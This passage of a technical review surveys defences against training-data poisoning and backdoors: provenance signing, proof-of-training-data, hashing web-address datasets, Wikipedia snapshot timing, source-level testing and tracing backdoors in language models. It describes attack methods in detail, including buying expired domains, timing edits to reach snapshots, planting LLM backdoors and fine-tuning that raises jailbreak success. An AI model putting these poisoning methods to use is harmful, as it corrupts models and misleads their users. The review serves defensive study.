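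Neither version of the paper reports the overhead of running the checks on training data. The 2021 version also assumes that all of VAMP's computers and software are secure, so it does not cover an intruder who alters the reviews on Harbour's machines before step 1. The conclusion of that version claims only to mitigate "one class" of poisoning attacks, which is more accurate than the title's claim to prevent poisoning.

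### What later systems add, and what they cost

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a Model Signing project for signing finished models. This corresponds roughly to the model signature in step 4 and the check in step 5. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that developers need other tools to record which data and earlier models went into the signed model. They give no costs for model signing.

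Their own system, Atlas, comes from Intel Labs and addresses a weakness in step 3. Many developers train on rented computers, and a dishonest operator could alter the data after the developer has checked it. Atlas runs training inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates even from the machine's operator. Software in that environment hashes everything that enters and leaves each step, records what the step did, and signs the record with a key generated there. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and Atlas stores all the records in an append-only hash tree. Before a step accepts an input, a verification service checks the input's signature and hash, then whether the previous step ran as expected, and then the input's earlier history.

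Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models. It added less than 8% overhead to training, and reusing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary and give few details. Atlas could protect data moving between the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation in large training runs, but hardware support for checking the GPUs themselves was still limited. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of protecting a large pretraining run. They also evaluated Atlas's security only by reasoning about its design, without trying any attacks.

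### Matching a model to its claimed training data

Proof that a dataset has not changed does not show that a developer trained a model on it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described proofs of training as a young field, and noted that developers usually made general claims about their data that nobody could verify. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to test such claims, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor uses checks that need less.

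One check relies on the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the examples. The developer has to derive the seed s from the data itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₙ) ∥ r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and r is a number the developer chooses to allow runs on the same data with different seeds. Altering a single example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This makes it impractical for a developer to train on forbidden data first and then construct an innocent dataset that would have led to the same model. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a hash tree, so that the developer can reveal only the examples the auditor needs.

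Another check uses the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the account of training is true, M should on average peak at the checkpoint that follows d's turn. The auditor can test a small sample this way and retrain only the suspicious stretches.

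Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 1% of the examples in each stretch of training. They could detect two training runs spliced together, invented checkpoints, and examples the developer claimed to have used but had skipped. The seed and memory checks required about 1.3% of the original computation, excluding any retraining. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because auditors cannot sample examples they don't know exist. The memory check missed it even when it equalled half the declared data in that stretch. An unusually large change in the model's parameters revealed the stretch, and retraining confirmed it.

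The smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of a stretch of about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up only about 0.05% of that stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method is also designed to catch dishonest developers, so an honest developer whose data contains poison would accurately report all of it, including the poison, and pass.

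### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

The systems described so far protect files that their creators can distribute. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user has to download the images separately. The five billion images listed in LAION-5B, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy are other reasons not to distribute the images. The content at the addresses can change while the signed list stays the same.

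*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could change the images in a dataset published as a list of web addresses. Web domains are held on short leases, and when a lease lapses, a new owner can decide what the old addresses return. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the creator of the list and the later user see different content. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.71% were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images, roughly 41,000, would have cost no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on its release date in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

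To test whether such small amounts mattered, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures for each target. They left the captions unchanged, because a real attacker could not edit them. For six of ten targets, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label. In a second test, a filter for explicit images wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. A thousand pictures are only 0.00025% of the dataset, but an attacker would need ones with suitable captions, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for each test instead of $60.

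The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests, returning only error messages. Over the monitoring period, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had already carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, the only suspicious domain with more than ten images belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, examining a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

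Their defence is to hash every picture when first collecting it and publish the hash h beside the address. The user's software downloads a picture x′, computes H(x′), and discards the picture if the result differs from h. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for LAION-400M would need only about 13 gigabytes. The real cost is the loss of usable data, which they measured by comparing their original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions with a new download in 2023:

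| Conceptual Captions 3M | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original download, 2018 | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

Carlini and colleagues say the hash check shrinks the dataset to a third of its size, but that reduction includes 0.4 million images that had already disappeared. The check itself would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million still available, or 62%. Most of the discarded images probably changed for harmless reasons, since websites routinely resize or recompress their pictures and the search for attacks found almost nothing suspicious. The surviving images may also be a skewed sample, because images from sites that never update their pictures are more likely to pass the check.

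A perceptual hash, such as the one COYO-700M supplies, would keep more of the data because it stays the same or nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed. However, an attacker can design a different picture to match the old hash, so it gives little protection against deliberate changes.

Hashes also fail if they cover the wrong data, nobody checks them, or they are made too late. One release of LAION-5B had hashes of the addresses and captions, which left the pictures unprotected. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes of the pictures, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify them. If nobody kept the original pictures and someone hashes a later download, the check will accept any poison already in that download.

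After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three lists that make up LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. Yet three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. This information and the $60 price date from the version for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so both may be out of date. Verifying the original hashes protects a user from this attack, however little it costs to carry out. A list without hashes is likely to become more exposed as it ages, because more of its domains expire. In PubFig, which dates from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains.

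The conference reviewers objected that the attack reveals no fundamental flaw because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that such protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. The reviewers are right that the remedy is old, but using it means losing images, which helps explain why people do without it. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

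### Wikipedia snapshots

Hashes cannot detect poisoning that happened before they were computed. Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and developers train on these snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they do, the vandalism remains in that snapshot and the snapshot's hash will still match.

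Wikipedia copied its articles into snapshots in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could estimate when each article would be copied. An attacker could therefore time an edit to be copied before it was reverted, whereas vandalism at a random moment would rarely coincide with the copying. Using these estimates and 18 months of edit history, which showed how long reversions took, they calculated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

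The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit reaches the snapshot, based on cautious assumptions about timing. It does not mean that an attacker would corrupt 6.5% of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. Those limits would matter much less to an attacker targeting a few articles, who could also try more than once. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

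One defence is to copy the articles in random order. Suppose that the snapshot takes 24 hours and that reviewers remove a malicious edit after 2.5 hours, the average in the English data. The attacker no longer knows when the article's turn will come, so the chance that it falls within those 2.5 hours is 2.5/24, and the share of articles protected is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

or about 89.5%, as Carlini and colleagues give it. That leaves 10.4% exposed, which looks worse than the 6.5% for Wikipedia without the defence. The two figures come from different calculations. The 6.5% allows for the attacker's errors in timing and for edits that reviewers remove almost at once. In the simpler model, an attacker who knew the exact moment of copying would always succeed, so random order cuts the success rate from 100% to 10.4%.

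The result holds only if articles are saved in an unpredictable order, spread evenly over the 24 hours. The English snapshot already takes nearly a day, but smaller editions finish sooner, and a five-hour snapshot would protect only half the articles. Reviewers must also recognise the edit as malicious, and the attacker must not restore it from another account after they remove it.

Reversion times also varied widely around the 2.5-hour average. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, while roughly a tenth took more than a day. An edit that lasts longer than the whole snapshot will be included regardless of the order in which articles are saved. An attacker who chose rarely visited articles could therefore do much better than 10.4%.

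The other proposal is to delay publication. Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. The corrections must be limited to those made by trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. This seems the better defence, since it works even if the attacker knows the timetable, and a one-day delay matters little to a developer whose training run will last weeks. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

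### What a valid signature leaves open

Neither defence is easy to apply to Common Crawl. Common Crawl has no moderators like Wikipedia's, who can correct a page before release. It also has no earlier trusted copy to compare its pages with, whereas the creator of an image list can hash the pictures before an attacker buys the domain. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker has to control more of them. That would make an attack harder for most attackers, but the Pravda network already repeats its articles across many domains. A developer can verify that an archive file is exactly the one Common Crawl published and still train on those articles.

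A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, but not that the data was sound to begin with. If Harbour had collected fake reviews before signing, the data would still pass the check, and removing those reviews later would make it fail.

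## Testing data by its source, and tracing faults back to it

Developers can test whether data was sound in the first place by training a model without some of it and checking whether the model improves. Provenance records help them decide which examples to leave out together. If a fault appears only after training, they can work backwards from the faulty output to the examples that caused it, and then to their source.

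### Reject on Negative Impact

An early version of this test protected a spam filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, which learns from labelled mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attack emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

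Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email Q before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random as a small training set T, and 50 more as a validation set V.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T with Q added.
3. Count the messages in V that each filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the difference.
5. Reject Q if adding it clearly increased the errors.

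In symbols, the impact of Q is the average of

errors on V after training on T ∪ {Q} − errors on V after training on T

In a preliminary test, RONI rejected all of these "dictionary" emails and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email, when added to the training data, reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by an average of at least 6.8. No ordinary spam message reduced it by an average of more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two groups.

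The conditions were unusually favourable. T contained only 20 other messages, so a single email made up about 5% of the training data. The dictionary emails were also very long. In one version of the attack, they made up 2% of the messages but contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset. A typical poisoned example in a large dataset has far less effect, which IBM's project page *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives as the reason that poison can escape RONI. The page adds that testing every example separately takes a lot of computation. For Harbour Data's 48,000 reviews, the developer would have to train at least 48,000 models.

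RONI also failed against a more selective attack, in which, for example, a contractor sends a customer spam containing the names of a rival's company, products and staff so that the customer's spam filter will block the rival's bid. RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because the message they cause the filter to block arrives later and V contains nothing like it. RONI would miss a backdoor for the same reason, since ordinary validation data does not contain the trigger.

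### Testing a whole source at once

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, applied the same idea to data segments. They reasoned that an attacker can usually take over only some sources, such as a few sensors or accounts, so the poison will be concentrated in a few segments. Leaving out a whole segment removes all its poison at once, which has a more visible effect than removing one example. It also takes less computation. To test Harbour's 12 labelling contractors, the developer would retrain the model 12 times instead of 48,000.

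Their first algorithm needs a trusted set:

1. Choose a provenance field, such as the device, and divide the untrusted data into segments by its values.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the first segment.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model without the segment is more accurate, flag the segment and remove it permanently.
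5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining segment.

With U for the untrusted data still in use, Dᵢ for the segment under test and T now for the trusted set, the rule is to flag Dᵢ if

accuracy on T after training on U < accuracy on T after training on U without Dᵢ

This rule has no safety margin. In a trusted set of 120 examples, each prediction accounts for 0.83 percentage points of accuracy, so the algorithm will discard a clean segment if removing it happens to correct a single prediction. The order of testing can also affect the result, because the algorithm tests early segments while poison from later ones is still in the data.

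The second algorithm is for developers who have no trusted set. It puts a random half of each segment into a training set and the other half into an evaluation set. For each segment, it trains one model on the whole training set and another without that segment. It then scores both models on the evaluation set, leaving out the segment's other half. If the model trained without the segment does better, the algorithm permanently removes both halves.

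The paper's prose description is a better guide for implementation than its pseudocode, because the pseudocode line that updates the evaluation set, taken literally, removes everything except the suspected segment.

### Why the source must also leave the evaluation data

Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate the second algorithm with logistic regression. Here, the model predicts label 1 when a number x is above a boundary and label 0 when it is below. They generate 200 genuine points for which the true boundary is 0. The labels are partly random, but the further x is above 0, the more likely the label is to be 1. A compromised source adds 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all falsely labelled 0. They use a random half of the data for training and the other half for evaluation.

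When the model is trained on all the data, its boundary is at 2.84 and it scores 82%. Without the poison, the boundary is at −0.20, which is nearly right, but the score falls to 78%. The algorithm would therefore keep the source, because removing it would appear to do harm.

The score falls because the evaluation data still contains about half of the poison, with its false labels:

| Evaluation points | Boundary at 2.84 | Boundary at −0.20 |
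|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, x = 1, labelled 0 | Counted as right | Counted as wrong |
| Poisoned, x = 10, labelled 0 | Counted as wrong | Counted as wrong |
| Genuine, x between 0 and 2.84, mostly labelled 1 | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |

The better model correctly predicts 1 for points at x = 1, but is marked wrong because the attacker labelled them 0. On average, about ten of these points are in the evaluation half. They outweigh the genuine points that the better model gets right and the poisoned one gets wrong, so the poisoned model scores higher.

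When the source's points are also removed from the evaluation data, accuracy rises from 82% to 93%, and the algorithm correctly flags the source. The paper uses 82% as the starting figure for both comparisons, but the algorithm would score both models on the reduced evaluation set, so its starting figure could differ slightly.

This step depends on provenance because, after the random split, only the source field links the suspected training points to the evaluation points from the same source.

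### How well it worked

In their main experiments, Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that supply data to a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest gap. They compared their first algorithm with a later, calibrated version of RONI that tests examples individually. Both methods used a trusted set of the same size.

The first attack took genuine points, switched their labels and moved them closer to the other class. Ten honest and two dishonest devices supplied 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned. Without a defence, the attack reduced accuracy by 20% on average. Testing by device needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on the genuine points. RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

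The second attack targeted a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 0s and was trained on 120 points, 20 of them poisoned. Testing by device helped considerably with 90 trusted points and was nearly perfect with 150, but 150 is more than the whole training set. A developer with 150 verified digits could train on those instead, and the paper does not compare its method with that option. The method is more useful where a small trusted set can check a large flow of new data. Harbour could verify 280 of its reviews, but these experiments do not show that 280 would be enough for a language model.

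A further experiment repeated the first attack with different numbers of compromised devices and of points per device. These are some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Testing by device | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
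| 10 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 72.0 | 92.6 |

With 10% of devices compromised, testing by device did worse than RONI at both 50 and 70 points per device. At 50 points, it also did worse than no defence. False alarms are the likely reason, because each one discards all the data from an honest device and there is little poison to remove in this setting.

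The paper states that neither method improves accuracy once half or more of the devices are compromised, but this refers to a separate run with 100 points per device. The table shows large gains at 50%, so half is not a general limit. The results also look noisy. With 50 points per device, testing by device reached 83.3% accuracy when half the devices were compromised but only 73.8% when 40% were, and there is no obvious reason why more poisoned data should raise accuracy. The paper also concludes that the method's advantage over RONI tends to shrink as devices contribute more points, but in the full table this is true only where 10% or 20% of devices are compromised.

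None of these experiments used the second algorithm. The paper's only evidence for it is the logistic-regression example, and Baracaldo and colleagues planned to evaluate the algorithm more fully later.

### Sources that are partly honest, collude or multiply

In the experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent none. Real attackers have little reason to keep poisoned and good data separate. Suppose that contractor a07 labelled 4,000 of Harbour's reviews and reversed only the labels on the 100 about one hotel chain. Leaving out a07 would also remove 3,900 good labels, so accuracy might well fall, and the algorithm would then keep the whole segment. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest combining fields, so the company could divide the data by both contractor and hotel chain. That would isolate the 100 bad labels, but it would also create many more segments to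 test, each with a weaker effect on the model and its own chance of a false alarm.

Even if a07 had poisoned everything, the accuracy test would catch only poison that lowers overall accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who aim to lower it. For backdoors, IBM recommends a different method that examines the trained model's internal activity.

The algorithms also assume that sources act independently. If a backdoor needs 50 poisoned examples and two accounts each supply 60, removing either account leaves the backdoor working, so neither account looks responsible. This would be true even if the developer had the trigger and could test for the backdoor directly. The developer could test accounts in pairs, but 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs. Collusion also undermines the second algorithm's main safeguard. When one account's examples are removed from the evaluation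 set, its partner's false labels remain there and continue to favour the poisoned model.

A third assumption is that an attacker cannot easily create new sources. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of card fraud, where someone can misreport a transaction but cannot change which account it belongs to, and can compromise only a limited number of accounts. But on a review site where accounts are free, an attacker can post 250 fake reviews from 250 accounts. Each segment then contains one review, and testing by account has the same weakness as RONI. Harbour could treat everything from site B as one segment, but flagging it would discard 8,750 honest reviews along with the 250 fakes. A field that costs money to fake, such as a verified booking, would be a better basis for segments.

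In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh propose a different defence against an attacker who poses as many sources. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Their defence, FoolsGold, looks for devices whose changes are too similar to one another, because fake devices working towards one goal tend to send similar changes. It doesn't require attackers to be in the minority. A similar check on Harbour's data would group accounts by what they post instead of assuming that each account is a separate person.

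All of this also requires provenance records that the attacker cannot forge, which is where the signatures and append-only logs described above are needed.

A skewed trusted set creates a different problem. If Harbour verified only reviews by Irish guests, reviews from a site used mainly by foreign guests might appear to lower accuracy, and the algorithm would then delete them as poison. Baracaldo and colleagues note that the algorithm could use any measure of performance, so Harbour could also measure accuracy on foreign guests' reviews to identify sources that make the model worse for that group, whether or not anyone intended it.

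### Influence functions

After a model produces a bad output, the developer can use influence functions to estimate which training examples made that output more likely. This avoids retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take an infeasible amount of computation.

The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss has one number for each parameter in the model, and shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Let g_z be the gradient for a training example z, and g_t the gradient for the bad output t. The other ingredient is the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. With n training examples, removing z would shift the parameters by approximately

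(1/n) H⁻¹ g_z

and would therefore change the model's loss on t by approximately

(1/n) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

If the result is positive, removing z would make the bad output less likely, so z may have contributed to it. For a model with a single parameter, with g_t = 2, g_z = 3, H = 4 and n = 1,000, removing z would raise the loss by 0.0015. Since only the ranking matters, developers usually drop the 1/n and compare the products g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

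The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large neural networks seldom reach. H is also far too big to compute directly. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested influence functions on a backdoor in an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million larger images, they stopped the unfinished computation after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor accuracy to the fact that an attack needs many poisoned examples acting together, so the effect of any one of them is small and hard to measure.

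### Tracing poison in groups

The method that Shan and colleagues developed searches for groups. It starts with one attack, consisting of an input xₐ and the wrong label yₐ that the model gave it, and progressively clears the innocent training data:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the last layer that would make the model forget the example, so that it gives every label equal probability.
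2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one cluster. This takes a short round of extra training, in which the copy learns to give equal probabilities for that cluster and the usual answers for everything else.
4. Give the copy the attack input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, clear the cluster. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
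5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no further cluster can be cleared.

With F for the original model, F⁻ for the copy and ℓ for the loss, the condition for clearing a cluster is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

Unlearning innocent data leaves the poison as a larger share of what the model has learned, so the attack should work at least as well as before. In the CIFAR-10 test, the original model's loss on the wrong label averaged 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the copy unlearned an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 after the copy unlearned a poisoned one.

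Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and recall from 96.8% to 99.9%. Five of the nine used attacks that leave the labels correct. On a machine with one graphics processor, the search took about two minutes for a set of 762 face photographs and three and a half hours for a set of 2.6 million.

Shan and colleagues also tested several ways an adaptive attacker could evade the search. They say the most effective one reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but one of their tables shows a larger drop. When the attacker filled the gap between the poisoned and clean clusters with 10,000 specially altered clean images, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. This also weakened the attack, reducing its success rate from almost 100% to 21%.

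The three attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the training data by default, a much larger share than 250 documents in a web-sized collection. These results therefore don't measure how precise the search would be when poison is very rare. Even a highly precise search can flag many clean examples in a large dataset. With 10% of ImageNet poisoned and both precision and recall at 99.1%, it would flag about 1,150 clean images.

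The search also needs the full training data and an example of the attack, so it can't trace a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

### Tracing faults in language models

Influence functions have done even worse at finding backdoors in language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of backdoor examples. They ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on an answer the trigger had produced. Of the 250 examples influence functions ranked highest, only 4% to 6% were poisoned, about as many as random selection would find.

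Almost all of the 250 examples ranked highest by their own method, RepT, were poisoned, with a precision of at least 99.7% for all three models. RepT uses the representation at one layer instead of gradients over all the model's parameters. For each example, it joins the representation at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the representation at the start of the answer. Roughly, the first part describes the prompt, and the second describes how the model's internal state would have to change to produce that answer. RepT then ranks training examples by how closely their combined list of numbers matches the one for the bad output.

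The result is impressive, but backdoor examples that share a trigger with the test prompt may be easy to find by similarity alone. The ranking also measures only whether RepT finds the planted examples, not whether removing them would fix the model.

A harder case is a fault that looks nothing like the data that caused it. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such answers back to the code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of the model's harmful answers. They reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5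 would mean that the scores separate the two kinds of code no better than chance.

The AUC was 0.865 for a model from the Mistral family and 0.604 for one from the Qwen family. The Qwen figure is too low for identifying individual bad examples, since a secure example would outrank an insecure one about 40% of the time. The Mistral result is much better, but searching for a few bad examples among many good ones would still produce many false alarms. The models had also been fine-tuned on the insecure code but not the secure code, so the test did not separate bad examples from good ones within one training set.

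The method needs little compute because it leaves out H, uses only the model's last four blocks of layers, and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. At that rate, a billion documents of similar length would take about 44 days on the same processors, so tracing faults through pretraining data would still be a substantial job.

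Some evidence suggests that these gradients reflect causes as well as resemblance. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on just 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients aligned with those of harmful ones. Attempts to make the model break its safety rules then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Reddy and colleagues tested the reverse by removing the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, that aligned most closely with unsafe answers. Attacks on models trained on the rest had success rates up to 22% lower, and the models kept most of their abilities. The removed data included arithmetic problems told as stories and failed attempts to use software tools. Nobody had planted these examples, and a filter for harmful words would probably not have flagged them.

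The cut removed nearly 188,000 examples, which is acceptable for a filter but not for an investigation into who caused a fault. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows how difficult this narrower task can be. It planted a conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B and compared several simple methods for finding the poison. The best method, which compared representations, recovered 49% of the poisoned examples on average, while random selection recovered 10.5%. After removal and retraining, the backdoor still worked 57% of the time, compared with 81% after random removal. The 57% figure varied by 41 points in either direction, which suggests that removal worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others. Methods based on gradient similarity recovered no more than 22% of the poison, and removing the examples they picked left the backdoor almost as effective as random removal did.

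The choice of gradients also makes a large difference. *GradSentry* (2026), which screens fine-tuning data without considering its source, found all the poison with almost no false alarms when it used gradients from the model's output layer, but only 20% of the poison when it used gradients from one set of weights in the first layer.

### From suspect examples to their source

Tracing produces a list of suspect examples, some of them wrongly flagged, and provenance records can make that list more useful. Suppose Harbour's model misjudges one hotel chain and a search flags 260 of the 48,000 reviews. If the flags were random, each of the twelve contractors would account for about 22. If a07 labelled 190 of the flagged reviews, the company has good reason to recheck all 4,000 of a07's labels, including any poisoned ones the search missed. The comparison has to allow for the size of each source,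 because Site A supplied most of the new reviews and so would also supply most of the false alarms.

The other fields can show how the poisoned data got in. If the flagged examples came from several suppliers but all entered through one server, the fault more likely lies with the server than with the suppliers. The remedies Shan and colleagues describe are to drop an unreliable supplier or to secure the server that an attacker broke into.

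In federated learning, the server never sees the training examples, but it does know which device sent each change to the model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) use this to trace a misclassified input to the devices responsible. They prove that their method, FLForensics, can separate malicious from honest devices under a formal definition of poisoning. They also report that it worked on five datasets, including against adaptive attackers.

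A source may supply poisoned data without being at fault. Someone may have stolen a07's password, or an honest supplier may have copied a poisoned web page. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs an input so that the search leads to an innocent supplier. They recommend assigning blame only with reliable provenance records, and having a person confirm the finding before anyone takes lasting action.

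## Flagging outliers in features and labels

Outlier detectors screen examples before training, using each example's label and its features, which are numbers that describe it, such as how often each word occurs in an email or how bright each pixel is in an image. They don't need a known fault to start from, as tracing does, or require training many models, as testing by source does. The detectors in this section take their features directly from the data, while those in the next section use a trained network's representations.

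### Distance from the class centre

The simplest detector compares each example with the average of its class. Harbour Data would turn every review into a list of word counts, then average the lists for the positive reviews and, separately, for the negative ones. Each average is a centroid. For an example with features x and label y, the score is the straight-line distance to the centroid μ_y of its class:

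s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

The developer picks a threshold distance, for instance one that only the farthest 5% of each class exceed, and discards every example beyond it. The computer goes through the data once to find the centroids and once to measure the distances, so even very large datasets are manageable.

Flagging examples that are far from their class average assumes that each class forms one compact cluster and that poisoned examples lie outside it. This assumption can fail in a dataset of reviews, for example, where a genuine review on an unusual subject can be farther from the average than a well-written fake.

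An outlier filter can limit the harm from poisoned data but not eliminate it. In a simple case, each example is a single number and the model learns the mean. Clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter discards anything more than 1.96 from 0. If 10% of the data is poison at 6, it would move the mean by 0.6, but the filter removes all of it. Poison at 1.9 passes the filter and moves the mean by about 0.20. This is slightly more than 10% of 1.9 because the filter also discards 5% of the clean values, which raises the poison's share of the data. Without the filter, the attacker could place the poison at 600 and move the mean by 60.

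### Disagreement with the neighbours

A second detector looks for labels that do not match those of similar examples. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses it to repair labels as well as to find bad ones:

1. For each example, find the k examples with the most similar features.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours, and the share that have it.
3. If the share reaches a threshold η, give the example that label.

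With k = 10 and η = 0.8, a review labelled negative would be relabelled positive if at least eight of its ten neighbours were labelled positive. A more cautious developer could have a person check the label instead.

This assumes that similar examples usually have the same label and that most of the neighbours are honest. The paper expects the most damaging false labels to lie far from the boundary between the classes, where genuine neighbours nearly all agree. Close to the boundary, the method also changes correct labels, especially when η is near 0.5. The paper expects these mistakes to affect both classes about equally, but this is doubtful when one class is much rarer. A genuine negative review will often have mostly positive neighbours if nearly all reviews are positive. (Outlier filters can harm minority groups in a similar way, as a later section explains.)

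The detector can also miss contractor a07's false labels. If all 100 reviews of the hotel chain resemble one another, their nearest neighbours have the same false label, so the detector finds no disagreement.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 48,000 reviews requires about 1.15 billion distance calculations, and a billion documents would require about 5 × 10¹⁷. Approximate searches reduce the work but can miss neighbours.

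A related detector scores each example by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It flags isolated examples rather than mismatched labels, and both studies described below tested it.

### Isolation forests

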